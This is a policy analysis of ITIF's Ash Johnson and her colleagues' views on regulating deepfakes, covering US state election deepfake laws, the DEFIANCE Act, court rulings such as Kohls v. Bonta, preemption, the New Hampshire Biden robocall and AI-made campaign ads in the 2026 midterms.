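# Ashley Johnson of ITIF on deepfakes and AI-generated election misinformation

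## Who Ashley Johnson is and what she has written about deepfakes

Ashley Johnson, who now publishes as Ash Johnson, is a senior policy manager at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank for science and technology policy. She works on internet policy, mainly privacy, children's online safety and platforms' responsibility for what users post. Deepfakes are a small part of that work. A deepfake is a realistic video, image or audio recording, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that depicts something that did not happen. Since 2019, a majority of US states have passed laws on the use of deepfakes in election campaigns. Johnson has written about misleading political speech, platform liability and deepfakes unrelated to elections, and the principles in that work are also relevant to the election laws.

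Johnson's ITIF staff profile, *Ash Johnson*, lists her fields as privacy, security, platform regulation, e-government and accessibility for people with disabilities. Before ITIF, she worked at Software.org: the BSA Foundation on diversity in the technology industry and on science and engineering education. She holds a master's degree in security policy from George Washington University and a bachelor's in sociology from Brigham Young University. In 2022 she was a senior policy analyst, according to Next TV's *Tech Group ITIF Offers Plan to Tackle Content Moderation ‘Crisis’*.

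Johnson's work appears under both Ashley and Ash, so finding it requires searching for both names. *Social Media and the First Amendment*, a Benton Institute notice for an ITIF panel, still listed her as Ashley in May 2024. Her 2026 statements use Ash, and ITIF has also changed the name on some of her earlier work. ITIF's *Require Transparent Content Moderation* (2022), for example, now credits "Ash Johnson and Daniel Castro" for a report whose original cover has Ashley.

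Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 as a nonprofit, and it describes itself as nonpartisan. Its stated mission is to promote "policy solutions that accelerate innovation and boost productivity". Its first principles include the beliefs that innovation is almost always a force for good, that regulation should burden innovation as little as possible while still meeting reasonable public goals, and that a firm should not face different requirements merely because it operates digitally. ITIF therefore starts from a presumption against rules aimed at a new technology. Johnson's preference for narrow rules fits that presumption, so her agreement with her employer adds little independent support for it.

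Corporations, charitable foundations and individuals fund ITIF's work. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and SpaceX among the companies that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Alphabet owns YouTube, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, so a law that made platforms responsible for deepfakes would directly affect both companies. The list also includes Universal Music, Disney and the Motion Picture Association, and entertainment companies have different interests, including control over digital copies of performers. Some donors therefore have money at stake in the rules Johnson writes about, but the list is not evidence that any of them shaped a particular argument, and ITIF cites an internal code of ethics that includes editorial independence.

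### Her record on the subject

Four items make up Johnson's record on deepfakes and misleading political content:

- October 2022: Johnson and Castro (2022), in *How to Address Political Speech on Social Media in the United States*, proposed reforms to content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions to remove, label, rank or leave up what users post.
- 16 May 2024: Johnson moderated ITIF's *Social Media and the First Amendment* (2024), a webinar with panelists from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, both civil liberties groups, and from NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies.
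- 13 January 2026: ITIF (2026) issued her statement in favor of the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let people sue over sexual deepfakes made of them without their consent.
- 10 June 2026: in ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI Deepfakes and Children's Safety* (2026), she objected to a reported deal that would tie the preemption of state AI laws (their displacement by federal law) to bills on digital replicas and children's safety.

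Johnson does not appear to have published anything devoted to election deepfake laws, or to have commented on them in the press in 2023 and 2024, under either name. Any account of her view of those laws is therefore an inference from the four items, which vary in strength as evidence. The 2022 report deals with political speech directly, but she wrote it with a co-author and before most of the state laws existed. She moderated the 2024 webinar and took no recorded position. The two 2026 statements are recent and hers alone, but they are short and respond to bills that are not about campaigns.

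Johnson has also addressed platform liability more broadly. In March 2023 she spoke at a conference on the fragility of Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for their users' posts. In October 2026 she criticized a German court for holding Meta liable for fraudulent ads placed by others. Of the twelve publications that ITIF listed for her between May and October 2026, nine concern privacy or children's online safety, and none is about deepfakes.

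Her colleagues have been more direct, chiefly Daniel Castro, her co-author in 2022, a vice president of ITIF and director of its Center for Data Innovation. In ITIF's *Testimony to the Alaska State Legislature* (2025), Castro spoke for the think tank on a bill about deepfakes in elections and supported a labeling requirement for campaigns. In early 2024 he also wrote "Joe Biden Did Not Approve This Fake Message" and a piece blaming lawmakers for the spread of fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift. That April, Atkinson and Jackie Whisman, who runs ITIF's development office, hosted a podcast episode on the subject, ITIF's *Navigating Deepfakes While Promoting Innovation With Ryan Long* (2024). Alex Ambrose, a policy analyst, spoke for ITIF (2025) when the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without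 consent. Johnson may well agree with all of this, but these are her colleagues' statements, and ITIF's detailed position on election deepfake laws comes from Castro.

### Three kinds of deepfake problem

A deepfake looks or sounds real but shows an event that didn't happen. An AI-made cartoon of a senator isn't a deepfake because it doesn't look real, and neither is genuine footage with a false caption, because the event it shows did happen. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* includes a 2020 description from the US Government Accountability Office, in which developers feed hundreds or thousands of images into a neural network until it can reconstruct a face. Making deepfakes has since become far easier. In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) called the November 2026 midterms the first national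 election in which generative AI was cheap, convincing and available to nearly everyone.

Debates about regulation often run together three uses of the technology that do different kinds of harm.

One use of deepfakes in elections is to depict a candidate falsely. In June 2023 the presidential campaign of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, posted fake images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, a former health official whom many on the right disliked. Any harm lay in what voters came to think of Trump, not in confusion about when or where to vote. This use is the closest to ordinary political argument, which includes exaggeration and satire, so it is the hardest to regulate without restricting legitimate speech.

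False information about how to vote, such as the wrong election date, polling place or registration rules, is a separate problem. It can be spread by plain text message, without AI or a candidate's face. An official can check it against the public record, whereas a dispute over a candidate's portrayal may lead a court to decide what is politically true. *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, uses this distinction to argue that a Massachusetts bill to prohibit deceptive election content would have been meaningfully limited if it had covered only the voting process and left out false endorsements.

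A single recording can both falsely depict a candidate and try to keep people from voting. The Atlantic Council's *The Big Story* (2024) describes phone calls in which a fake voice of President Joe Biden urged New Hampshire voters to sit out the Democratic primary. Some cases fit neither description well. Powers Gardner and Cleland cite a report by the Los Angeles County registrar that, during California's June 2026 primary, people used AI to manipulate footage of ballot counting, misrepresenting the count to support claims of fraud.

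The remaining group is sexual images made without consent. These images harm the person shown even when nobody is deceived, so labeling them as fake does little to repair the harm. Legislatures have found this case much easier. Ballotpedia counted 46 states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes in January 2026, and by August only Ohio and New Mexico lacked one, according to its *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). Johnson's January 2026 statement is about this group. Someone can consistently support a remedy for victims of sexual deepfakes and oppose a ban on fabricated campaign videos, so the statement is weak evidence of her view on such a ban.

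### Section 230 and strict scrutiny

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of someone else's material. A candidate defamed by a deepfake can sue the person who made it, but ordinarily cannot sue the platform that carried it. Exceptions to the shield include federal criminal law and intellectual property. Section 230 also overrides state laws that conflict with it. California's AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, but in August 2025 federal judge John Mendez relied on Section 230 to bar the state from enforcing it against X and Rumble, Ballotpedia reports. He did not rule on the platforms' free speech claims.

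A US law that restricts speech because of its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, a First Amendment test that protects speakers as well as platforms. The government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest, such as the integrity of an election, and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Johnson and Castro listed obscenity, defamation, fraud and incitement to violence as speech without this protection. Legislators therefore have a reason to fit deepfake rules into these categories, and a 2025 Maryland bill tried to do so by placing deceptive synthetic media under the definition of fraud. The R Street Institute considered the attempt thoughtful but doubted that the bill would survive, and thought a narrow labeling rule would have a better chance in court than a ban.

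### The spread of state laws

Election deepfake laws ban, restrict or require labels on deceptive synthetic media about candidates or voting. California and Texas passed the first in 2019, and most of the others date from 2024 or later. By R Street Institute's count, 16 states acted in 2024, bringing the total to 20. Ballotpedia's count rose from 21 to 28 between January and July 2025 and was still 28 on 9 January 2026.

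The best figure for late 2026 is 31. The National Conference of State Legislatures reached it in June, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), and Powers Gardner and Cleland still used it on 3 November, the day of the midterms. Vermont's law took effect in March and Maryland's in June. Louisiana passed one law on campaign calls in May and another on campaign advertisements in June.

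Other counts differ slightly. Maryland was the 30th state to act, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*. At the end of June, *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, put the number at more than 30, but two months later Curi and Deehan (2026) gave 29 in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*. The trackers probably use different criteria for which statutes qualify. Laws can also lapse, as in Massachusetts, where a provision enacted in November 2024 expired the following February. The state went into the 2026 midterms with no law of this kind.

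Of the 31 states in the June count, 28 require disclosure, meaning that content made or altered with AI must be labeled as such. The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, prohibit certain election deepfakes even when they carry a warning. In early 2025, R Street Institute listed the states with prohibitions as California, Minnesota and Texas. Judge Mendez permanently blocked California's ban, AB 2839, on First Amendment grounds in August 2025, and the state has appealed. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* notes that a separate California statute, AB 2355, requires political committees to label AI-made advertisements.

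The number of states with these laws is a poor measure of how much campaign material they cover. Many of the laws apply only near an election, typically in the last 60 to 120 days. Louisiana's advertising law excludes candidates for federal office, so it doesn't require an AI warning on a fabricated video of someone running for Congress. As of June 2026, federal law did not yet regulate such advertisements either, according to the Wiley alert.

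## Targeted rules or broad bans

Johnson's most direct statement on how to regulate deepfakes is about sexual images, not elections. ITIF published it on 13 January 2026 as "The DEFIANCE Act Shows How to Govern AI Without Overreach". The Senate passed the bill unanimously the same day, during an outcry over sexual images on Elon Musk's X, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026).

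### The argument for the DEFIANCE Act

Johnson's argument has four premises. The harm is specific, because a real person appears in a sexual image without consent. Those who create the fake or knowingly spread it are responsible. Victims need a remedy, which in this bill is a right to sue. Congress can provide that remedy without changing Section 230. Together the premises describe a targeted rule, one aimed at a defined harm and the person who knowingly causes it rather than at a technology or a whole class of content.

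The bill's terms closely match this argument. Semblen, a site that tracks lawmakers' positions, summarizes them in *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. A person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly created or circulated it, asked for and received a copy, or kept one to pass on. The defendant must have known that the person did not consent, or recklessly ignored the possibility. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A victim could instead claim actual losses plus the defendant's profits. Victims would have ten years to sue, and labeling the image as fake would be no defense.

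A right to sue helps only if the victim can find the person who made the image and that person can pay. Leaving Section 230 intact adds to the difficulty, because the platform is usually the easiest defendant to find. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a separate 2025 law, partly addresses this problem by requiring platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

Support for the bill extends beyond think tanks that favor light regulation. In *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, the digital rights group Fight for the Future praises it for a reason close to Johnson's, that its specificity protects online speech from censorship. But the House has not voted on the bill, which was still stalled there on 17 November 2026, when Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to lobby for it, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). In the previous Congress, too,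 the Senate passed the measure by unanimous consent and the House let it stall, The Washington Times (2026) noted. If the House does not act before this Congress ends, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

### How far the argument carries over to elections

Johnson has not applied these premises to election deepfakes, so the following comparison is analysis, not a report of her view.

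Johnson's premise about responsibility applies easily to political deepfakes. A law can punish a consultant who knowingly fabricates a candidate's confession while sparing a voter who shares the recording believing it is real. Lawmakers can also leave Section 230 unchanged as easily for political deepfakes as for sexual ones.

The premise about harm is harder to apply to election deepfakes. A sexual deepfake injures the person shown as soon as it circulates, and it has little claim to be part of public debate. A fake of a candidate does political damage by changing what voters believe, which is difficult to trace, and it may be satire or criticism. Speech also does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. Stewart and Littau, in *The Right to Lie with AI*, trace strong protection for false political speech to *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court decision, and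 conclude that most provisions in the state deepfake laws face significant constitutional hurdles.

Election deepfake laws also raise the problem of who can sue. A candidate is an identifiable victim and can already sue for defamation. But these laws usually exist to protect voters as well, and letting every deceived voter sue would create a vast number of potential plaintiffs.

Johnson's premises therefore support a rule against knowingly giving voters false instructions, or against knowingly defaming a candidate in a way that causes real damage. They give much less support to a general ban on deceptive depictions of politicians, like the one California tried in 2024.

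### California's AB 2839

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839 on 17 September 2024, and it took effect immediately. It prohibited people from knowingly distributing, with malice, election communications that contained "materially deceptive" digital content. In US speech law, malice normally means knowing that something is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The ban applied for 120 days before an election. For content about election officials, it continued for 60 days afterward, as Larkin (2025) explains in *Regulating Election Deepfakes*.

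On paper, the law had several of the limits a targeted rule needs. It covered only content that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The content also had to be likely either to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in the outcome by misrepresenting officials or voting equipment. Satire was lawful if it carried a notice that it had been manipulated for satire or parody. In a video, the notice had to be at least as large as any other text on screen.

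Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", sued on the day Newsom signed the law. In July he had posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". His lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, write in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that he had labeled it as parody. Newsom had denounced the video and endorsed laws against such material. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, objected that the law could punish even someone who shared a fake to expose it, and compared requiring the satire notice to making a comedian announce each joke.

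In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), Judge John Mendez preliminarily blocked most of the law on 2 October 2024, leaving one part about audio in force. He found that California had not used the least restrictive means of advancing its interest. Ballotpedia quotes him calling most of the statute "a hammer instead of a scalpel".

His final ruling followed on 29 August 2025. The U.S. District Court, E.D. California, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. The state lost on how it had gone about it:

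- The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed those that helped one, which Mendez treated as discrimination by viewpoint. It also gave candidates and broadcasters easier terms than ordinary speakers.
- It reached beyond defamation and fraud. Content needed only to be "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and nobody had to prove that a voter relied on it or that it injured anyone.
- Any recipient could sue, even over a repost. The court saw a real risk of malicious lawsuits that would discourage lawful speech.
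- The satire notice could fill the whole screen in many videos. A compulsory disclaimer, Mendez wrote, "would kill the joke".

He also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

Mendez named several narrower options. California could prohibit falsehoods that cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. It could also limit the right to sue to candidates who had suffered real harm. These options resemble Johnson's premises about a defined harm and an identifiable victim, so the ruling offers some independent support for her general approach, though not for any view she has expressed about California.

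The court's reasoning about counter-speech is weaker. California's expert argued that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to two tools already in use on X, the crowd-written corrections called Community Notes and the chatbot Grok. Their use doesn't establish that corrections reach voters before they vote. But strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state, so the judge did not have to find that the alternatives work, and he held that California had not shown they would fail.

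The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) defended AB 2839 in a brief that the Cyberlaw Clinic describes in *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case* (2025). EPIC compared the statute to laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness, but the ruling notes that EPIC conceded the statute "sweeps more broadly".

California filed an appeal on 19 September 2025, but it may not cover this ruling. Kohls's lawyers and MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* both describe appellate briefs about AB 2655, the companion law on platforms.

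Courts in two other states have since ruled the same way. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down a Hawaii law against deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Montana's law covered deceptive AI content within 60 days of an election, and the dispute there was over mailers showing three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). On the eve of the hearing, the state's campaign regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, as lawyers for the committee behind the mailers announced in *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee that September on First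 Amendment grounds, Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. All of these are trial court decisions that don't bind courts elsewhere, but they make a broad ban look unlikely to survive a legal challenge.

### The case for acting before the vote

Supporters of bans have a good reply to the advice to rely on corrections and lawsuits. A fake released a few days before a vote may sway voters before anyone can expose it, and damages awarded a year later do not change who won. At a Senate hearing in April 2024, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), Senator Richard Blumenthal added that the danger may be greatest in small races. A fake of a city council candidate may get none of the national scrutiny that a fake of a president would, particularly where the local newspaper has closed. Senator Amy Klobuchar described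 a doctored photograph, made without AI, that placed "Defund the Police" signs at a rally she had attended. X and Meta labeled it, but removing it took about a day.

The argument is convincing about the limits of correction but less so about what a ban would add. Kohls waited two weeks for a decision on his urgent request to block AB 2839, and a candidate asking a judge to stop a fake in the last weekend of a campaign could face a similar delay. A ban would therefore have to work mainly by deterring people in advance. There is little evidence that the state laws have done so, and Larkin found no apparent prosecutions for manipulated media in the 2024 elections.

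The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, promoted at the hearing and sponsored by Klobuchar and Republican senator Josh Hawley, would prohibit deceptive political deepfakes. Like AB 2839, it targets deceptive portrayals, so it would probably face similar questions in court about satire and proof of harm.

Adam Schiff first introduced the AI Ads Act in 2024 and reintroduced it in the Senate on 30 July 2026. It would amend federal campaign law to prohibit using AI to represent candidates or committees falsely and to solicit campaign funds, according to WSJ Free Expression's *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine*, an opinion piece critical of the bill. Its backers say it covers fraudulent misrepresentation and does not cover satire. The fundraising part of the bill is closer to a targeted rule than a ban on deceptive portrayals is, because raising money in a candidate's cloned voice causes a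 defined harm to donors.

Critics quoted in the same piece say the bill is too broad because it would apply to anyone purporting to act for a campaign and would drop the requirement that the misrepresentation damage an opponent. Alex Sharpe of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argued that this requirement had helped keep the law tied to fraud. The bill also singles out AI. Under ITIF's principle that rules should not depend on the technology, it would be better to strengthen the ban on campaign impersonation whatever tool is used, though Johnson has not said so about this bill. Neither bill had become law by September 2026, when Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* described campaigns working without federal rules on AI in elections.

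### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-known US election deepfake is a useful test of existing law because New Hampshire had no deepfake statute at the time. Two days before the state's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in a voice that resembled Joe Biden's. It used one of his stock phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and falsely told listeners that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November. Ramer (2024) reported in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans street magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer said he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI and that he had spent about $500.

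Several existing laws applied to the call. New Hampshire investigated it under the state's voter suppression statute, and prosecutors brought 26 charges against Kramer, including suppressing votes, intimidating voters and posing as a candidate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, fined him $6 million for breaking rules on call spoofing and caller ID, Larkin writes. State and federal authorities also sent cease-and-desist orders to two Texas companies that helped transmit the calls.

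In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of every charge it heard. He had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, and that the voter suppression law therefore did not apply.

The outcome offers mixed support for relying on existing law instead of new deepfake statutes. Existing laws covered the conduct, and investigators identified Kramer within weeks, with help from the magician, who took his story to NBC News. But the large penalty depended on how Kramer placed the calls. The caller ID rules would not have applied if he had posted the same recording on social media. The charges that addressed deceiving voters produced no conviction.

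The acquittal suggests a narrower fix than a ban on deepfakes: a law against knowingly giving voters false information about their right to vote, written to cover every contest the state runs. That would directly address Kramer's defense. It would apply equally to a cloned voice, a human impressionist and a text message, and it falls within the area that Mendez thought California could regulate. The acquittal does not show that a ban on deepfakes would have worked better. A jury might have acquitted him under a ban too, and no law could have recalled messages sent on a Sunday before a Tuesday vote. Rather than adopt such a targeted law, New Hampshire passed one requiring a disclaimer on deepfakes that appear within 90 days of an election.

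### Preemption and the state laws

Johnson's June 2026 statement concerns which level of government should write AI rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn was reportedly negotiating a deal with the White House in which Congress would preempt state AI laws in exchange for advancing three other measures. Two were children's safety bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the App Store Accountability Act. The third, the NO FAKES Act, would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness, with platform liability of up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026).

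Johnson supported preemption but opposed tying it to the three bills. In her ITIF statement, she said Congress had made a mistake in 2025 when it dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a spending bill. She said preemption would prevent "regulatory fragmentation", while existing laws flexible enough to govern AI would continue to do so. She argued that the three bills had flaws that would hinder innovation, and that tying them to preemption could sabotage the debate on each issue. She wanted Congress to pass preemption on its own and keep working on children's safety and digital replicas separately.

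The state election laws partly support her worry about fragmentation. Larkin found that 18 states used five main terms for the material they regulate. Texas applied its rule for 30 days before an election, New Hampshire for 90 and California for 120. A campaign that advertises in several states has to follow each state's rules, and Shapanka saw no consensus emerging.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that has helped several states draft deepfake legislation, had made the opposite case in a 2025 letter to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Blackburn. It argued that states had acted where Congress had not, so preemption would remove protections without replacing them. By its count, two-thirds of the states had banned AI-made sexual deepfakes and given victims a right to sue, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not provide. Half had laws on election deepfakes. The group wanted a federal minimum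 that states could exceed. It also argued that state rules do not harm innovation, since AI companies were booming under them. That evidence is thin, because the companies could have grown quickly in spite of the rules, many of which were new.

Johnson's statement did not mention election deepfakes, and the effect of federal preemption on state laws against them would depend on how Congress worded it. A law that expressly regulates AI-generated media would be more likely to be preempted than a general law on defamation or voter suppression. If Congress displaced the state election deepfake laws without passing a federal one, voters would rely on general laws like those that produced a fine but no conviction in New Hampshire.

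The order in which Congress acts also matters for the remedy Johnson endorsed in January. The DEFIANCE Act would give victims a federal right to sue and leave in place state laws that protect them at least as well. While the bill is stalled in the House, many victims rely on state law for that right. If Congress first passed a broad preemption law without an exception for those state laws, these victims could lose their right to sue before a federal one replaced it.

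## Labels on AI-made political content

Most states with election deepfake laws require labels rather than banning the content outright. Where labels are required, a campaign may still run a video of an opponent doing something that never happened, but it must tell viewers that the video is fake or made with the help of AI. The advertiser must work out whether the law covers the content, the sponsor and the date, and then add a notice that people can read or hear. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, Colorado and Washington also require a tag in the file's metadata, descriptive information that viewers don't normally see.

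### Three designs for a disclosure requirement

The broadest kind of labeling rule covers any use of AI. California's AB 2355, which applies to AI-made advertisements from political committees, comes closest. Advertisers can comply without judging how viewers will understand an ad, because they only need to know how they made it. The drawback is that the rule requires the same label for a computer-generated handshake as for a fabricated confession.

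A narrower rule requires a label only on deceptive depictions, so whether an ad needs one depends on what it shows and often on the sponsor's intent. Goldberg (2025) explains in *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details* that to win a criminal case in Florida, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the sponsor left out a required disclaimer and intended "to injure a candidate or to deceive".

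A state can also ban deceptive deepfakes but exempt those labeled as fake, as California's AB 2839 did for satire. Goldberg similarly describes the 16 state laws of 2024 as prohibitions on deepfakes without labels. An advertiser who adds the notice is safe under either of these narrower designs. If the advertiser leaves it out, a ban punishes the deceptive ad itself rather than the missing notice, so courts may scrutinize the law more strictly.

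State laws also differ in what a plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove. In Arizona, a plaintiff must show that the sponsor knew the content was false and intended both to harm the candidate's reputation and to mislead. In Utah, it is enough that the sponsor intended to influence voting, as nearly every sponsor of a political advertisement does.

### Castro's testimony in Alaska

*AI, Deepfakes, Cybersecurity, and Data Transfers* (Castro 2025), presented to an Alaska Senate committee on 29 April 2025, contains ITIF's fullest account of labels. The state's Senate Bill 2 combined rules on election deepfakes with rules on state agencies' use of AI, including regular inventories of the systems they use for important decisions.

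Castro accepted a fairly strong rule for elections. He said a state could make it unlawful for campaigns and other political organizations to knowingly distribute deceptive media that uses a person's likeness to damage a candidate, unless a clear label tells viewers the content is fake.

Most of the conditions he attached would keep the rule from becoming a general label on AI. He wanted the same duty to apply to all deceptive media, however the sponsor made it, because a skilled impersonator with makeup can produce much the same result as a deepfake. He also wanted the notice to warn about deception instead of technology, so he preferred California's wording, which says that an image or recording "has been manipulated", to a statement that AI created it. He thought this wording told voters more and avoided giving AI a bad name. Protecting the technology's reputation is part of ITIF's mission.

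Castro would have exempted many uses that the candidate consents to. A campaign might generate videos of its candidate answering questions or speaking a language the candidate doesn't know. He argued that voters would stop paying attention to labels if lawmakers required them on most digital media. This is plausible, but he cited no evidence for it in his testimony.

Many voters object even to the uses he considers reasonable. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, cites a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which 84 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to generate a voice that sounds like its own candidate. For a video of an opponent saying something they never said, the figure was 95 percent. The survey did not measure whether a label would change this disapproval,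 but it suggests that voters want to know about more than the attacks Castro's rule would cover.

His wording is also legally weak because it covers fakes that injure a candidate or turn voters against one, but not fakes that make a candidate look better. Four months later, Judge Mendez treated the same imbalance in AB 2839 as viewpoint discrimination. Castro's version might do better in court because a label is a lighter burden than a ban, but extending it to flattering deepfakes would remove the problem.

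Johnson's preference for targeted rules fits labeling deceptive depictions better than labeling all AI use, though she does not appear to have said so.

### Whether AI was the problem in 2024

Evidence from the 2024 elections supports Castro's case for treating AI fakes and other fakes alike. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half of the uses it examined were not deceptive, and that someone could have made content similar to the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan had also argued that distribution is the main bottleneck for influence operations. Generative AI reduces the cost of making misinformation, but not the cost of distributing it.

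A collection of known cases leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, and it can't show how many votes any fake changed. But researchers at Purdue University, who built a separate database of political deepfakes, found a similar pattern. According to *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024), most of the incidents they recorded were satire, followed by attempts to harm someone's reputation and then entertainment.

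Much of the misinformation that spread widely in 2024 didn't need AI. Tuquero describes "cheap fakes", genuine footage that someone has edited deceptively with ordinary tools. In one video, a woman falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run crash. Analysts tied it to a Russian network, which had used an actor and a staged scene. A rule requiring labels on AI content would not have applied to the cheap fakes or the staged video. A rule about deceptive depictions could have covered some of the edited footage.

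Some politicians took advantage of confusion about AI by dismissing real material as fake. Donald Trump falsely said that the crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. Labels on fakes do little to prevent this. In ITIF's 2024 podcast, Robert Atkinson suggested a different approach, using digital signatures to let people confirm that something is genuine. His guest, the lawyer Ryan Long, answered that no single technology can authenticate everything.

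Daniel Schiff, one of the Purdue researchers, thought that detection, public awareness and outright bans had all helped limit the damage in 2024. His claim is hard to test because nobody can observe the same election without those measures. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, emphasize instead that votes depend heavily on party loyalty, identity and social circumstances, so a new way to make persuasive content changes less than many commentators expect.

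### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. Nine days after the 2026 midterms, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the total for those elections was $187 million.

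That figure appears to extend Wesleyan's count, since the comparison with 2024 matches. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes the method. Researchers follow news reports, search for ads with AI disclaimers and watch for AI visuals, then use the tracking firm AdImpact's estimates of spending on each ad. The total covers all broadcast television, internet-connected television and online ads that they identify as made or enhanced with AI.

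The $187 million covers more than deepfakes, because AI use in these ads ranges from a substitute for stock footage to a candidate's likeness, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The count also misses AI use that the researchers can't detect. Spending on ads identified as using AI was still a small part of campaign advertising. Wesleyan had identified just under $80 million by early September, while spending on all political ads had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026).

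Some of the ads were so plainly fanciful that a label would have told most viewers little they couldn't already see. One showed California's governor, Gavin Newsom, operating a robotic Democratic Party machine that picked his successor, according to The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in the Texas Senate primary, John Cornyn posted an AI video of his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog" without any disclosure.

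Ads about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in the same Texas race, are better examples of why a label might matter. The Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented monologue on God and gender. A group called Citizens for Sanity made a lifelike Talarico say that Jesus "was a radical feminist", according to PolitiFact. The crayon is a fairly clear sign of mockery, but viewers who knew little about Talarico could have taken the words for his own, so they are the ones who most need a label.

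Labels became less common as the campaign went on. In May, 48 percent of the AI ads had labels, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. The share was much lower in the September update and in Greenwood's report of the October count.

| Wesleyan count, 2026 | AI ads identified | Estimated spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
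| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| October | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |

In September, unlabeled ads made up 69 percent of the ads but 78 percent of the spending. The researchers find some ads by searching for disclaimers, so their sample probably includes too many labeled ones, and the true share of AI ads with a label may be even lower.

These figures do not show how many sponsors broke the law. Because federal and state rules have gaps, an unlabeled ad with a computer-generated handshake might have been lawful everywhere it ran. To measure compliance, researchers would need to check each ad against the law in force where and when it ran.

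### What a label does for viewers

The Wesleyan counts record whether an ad had a disclaimer, not whether anyone noticed it. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, told Rogelberg that ads may influence even voters who recognize them as AI. He offered this as a warning, not as an experimental result.

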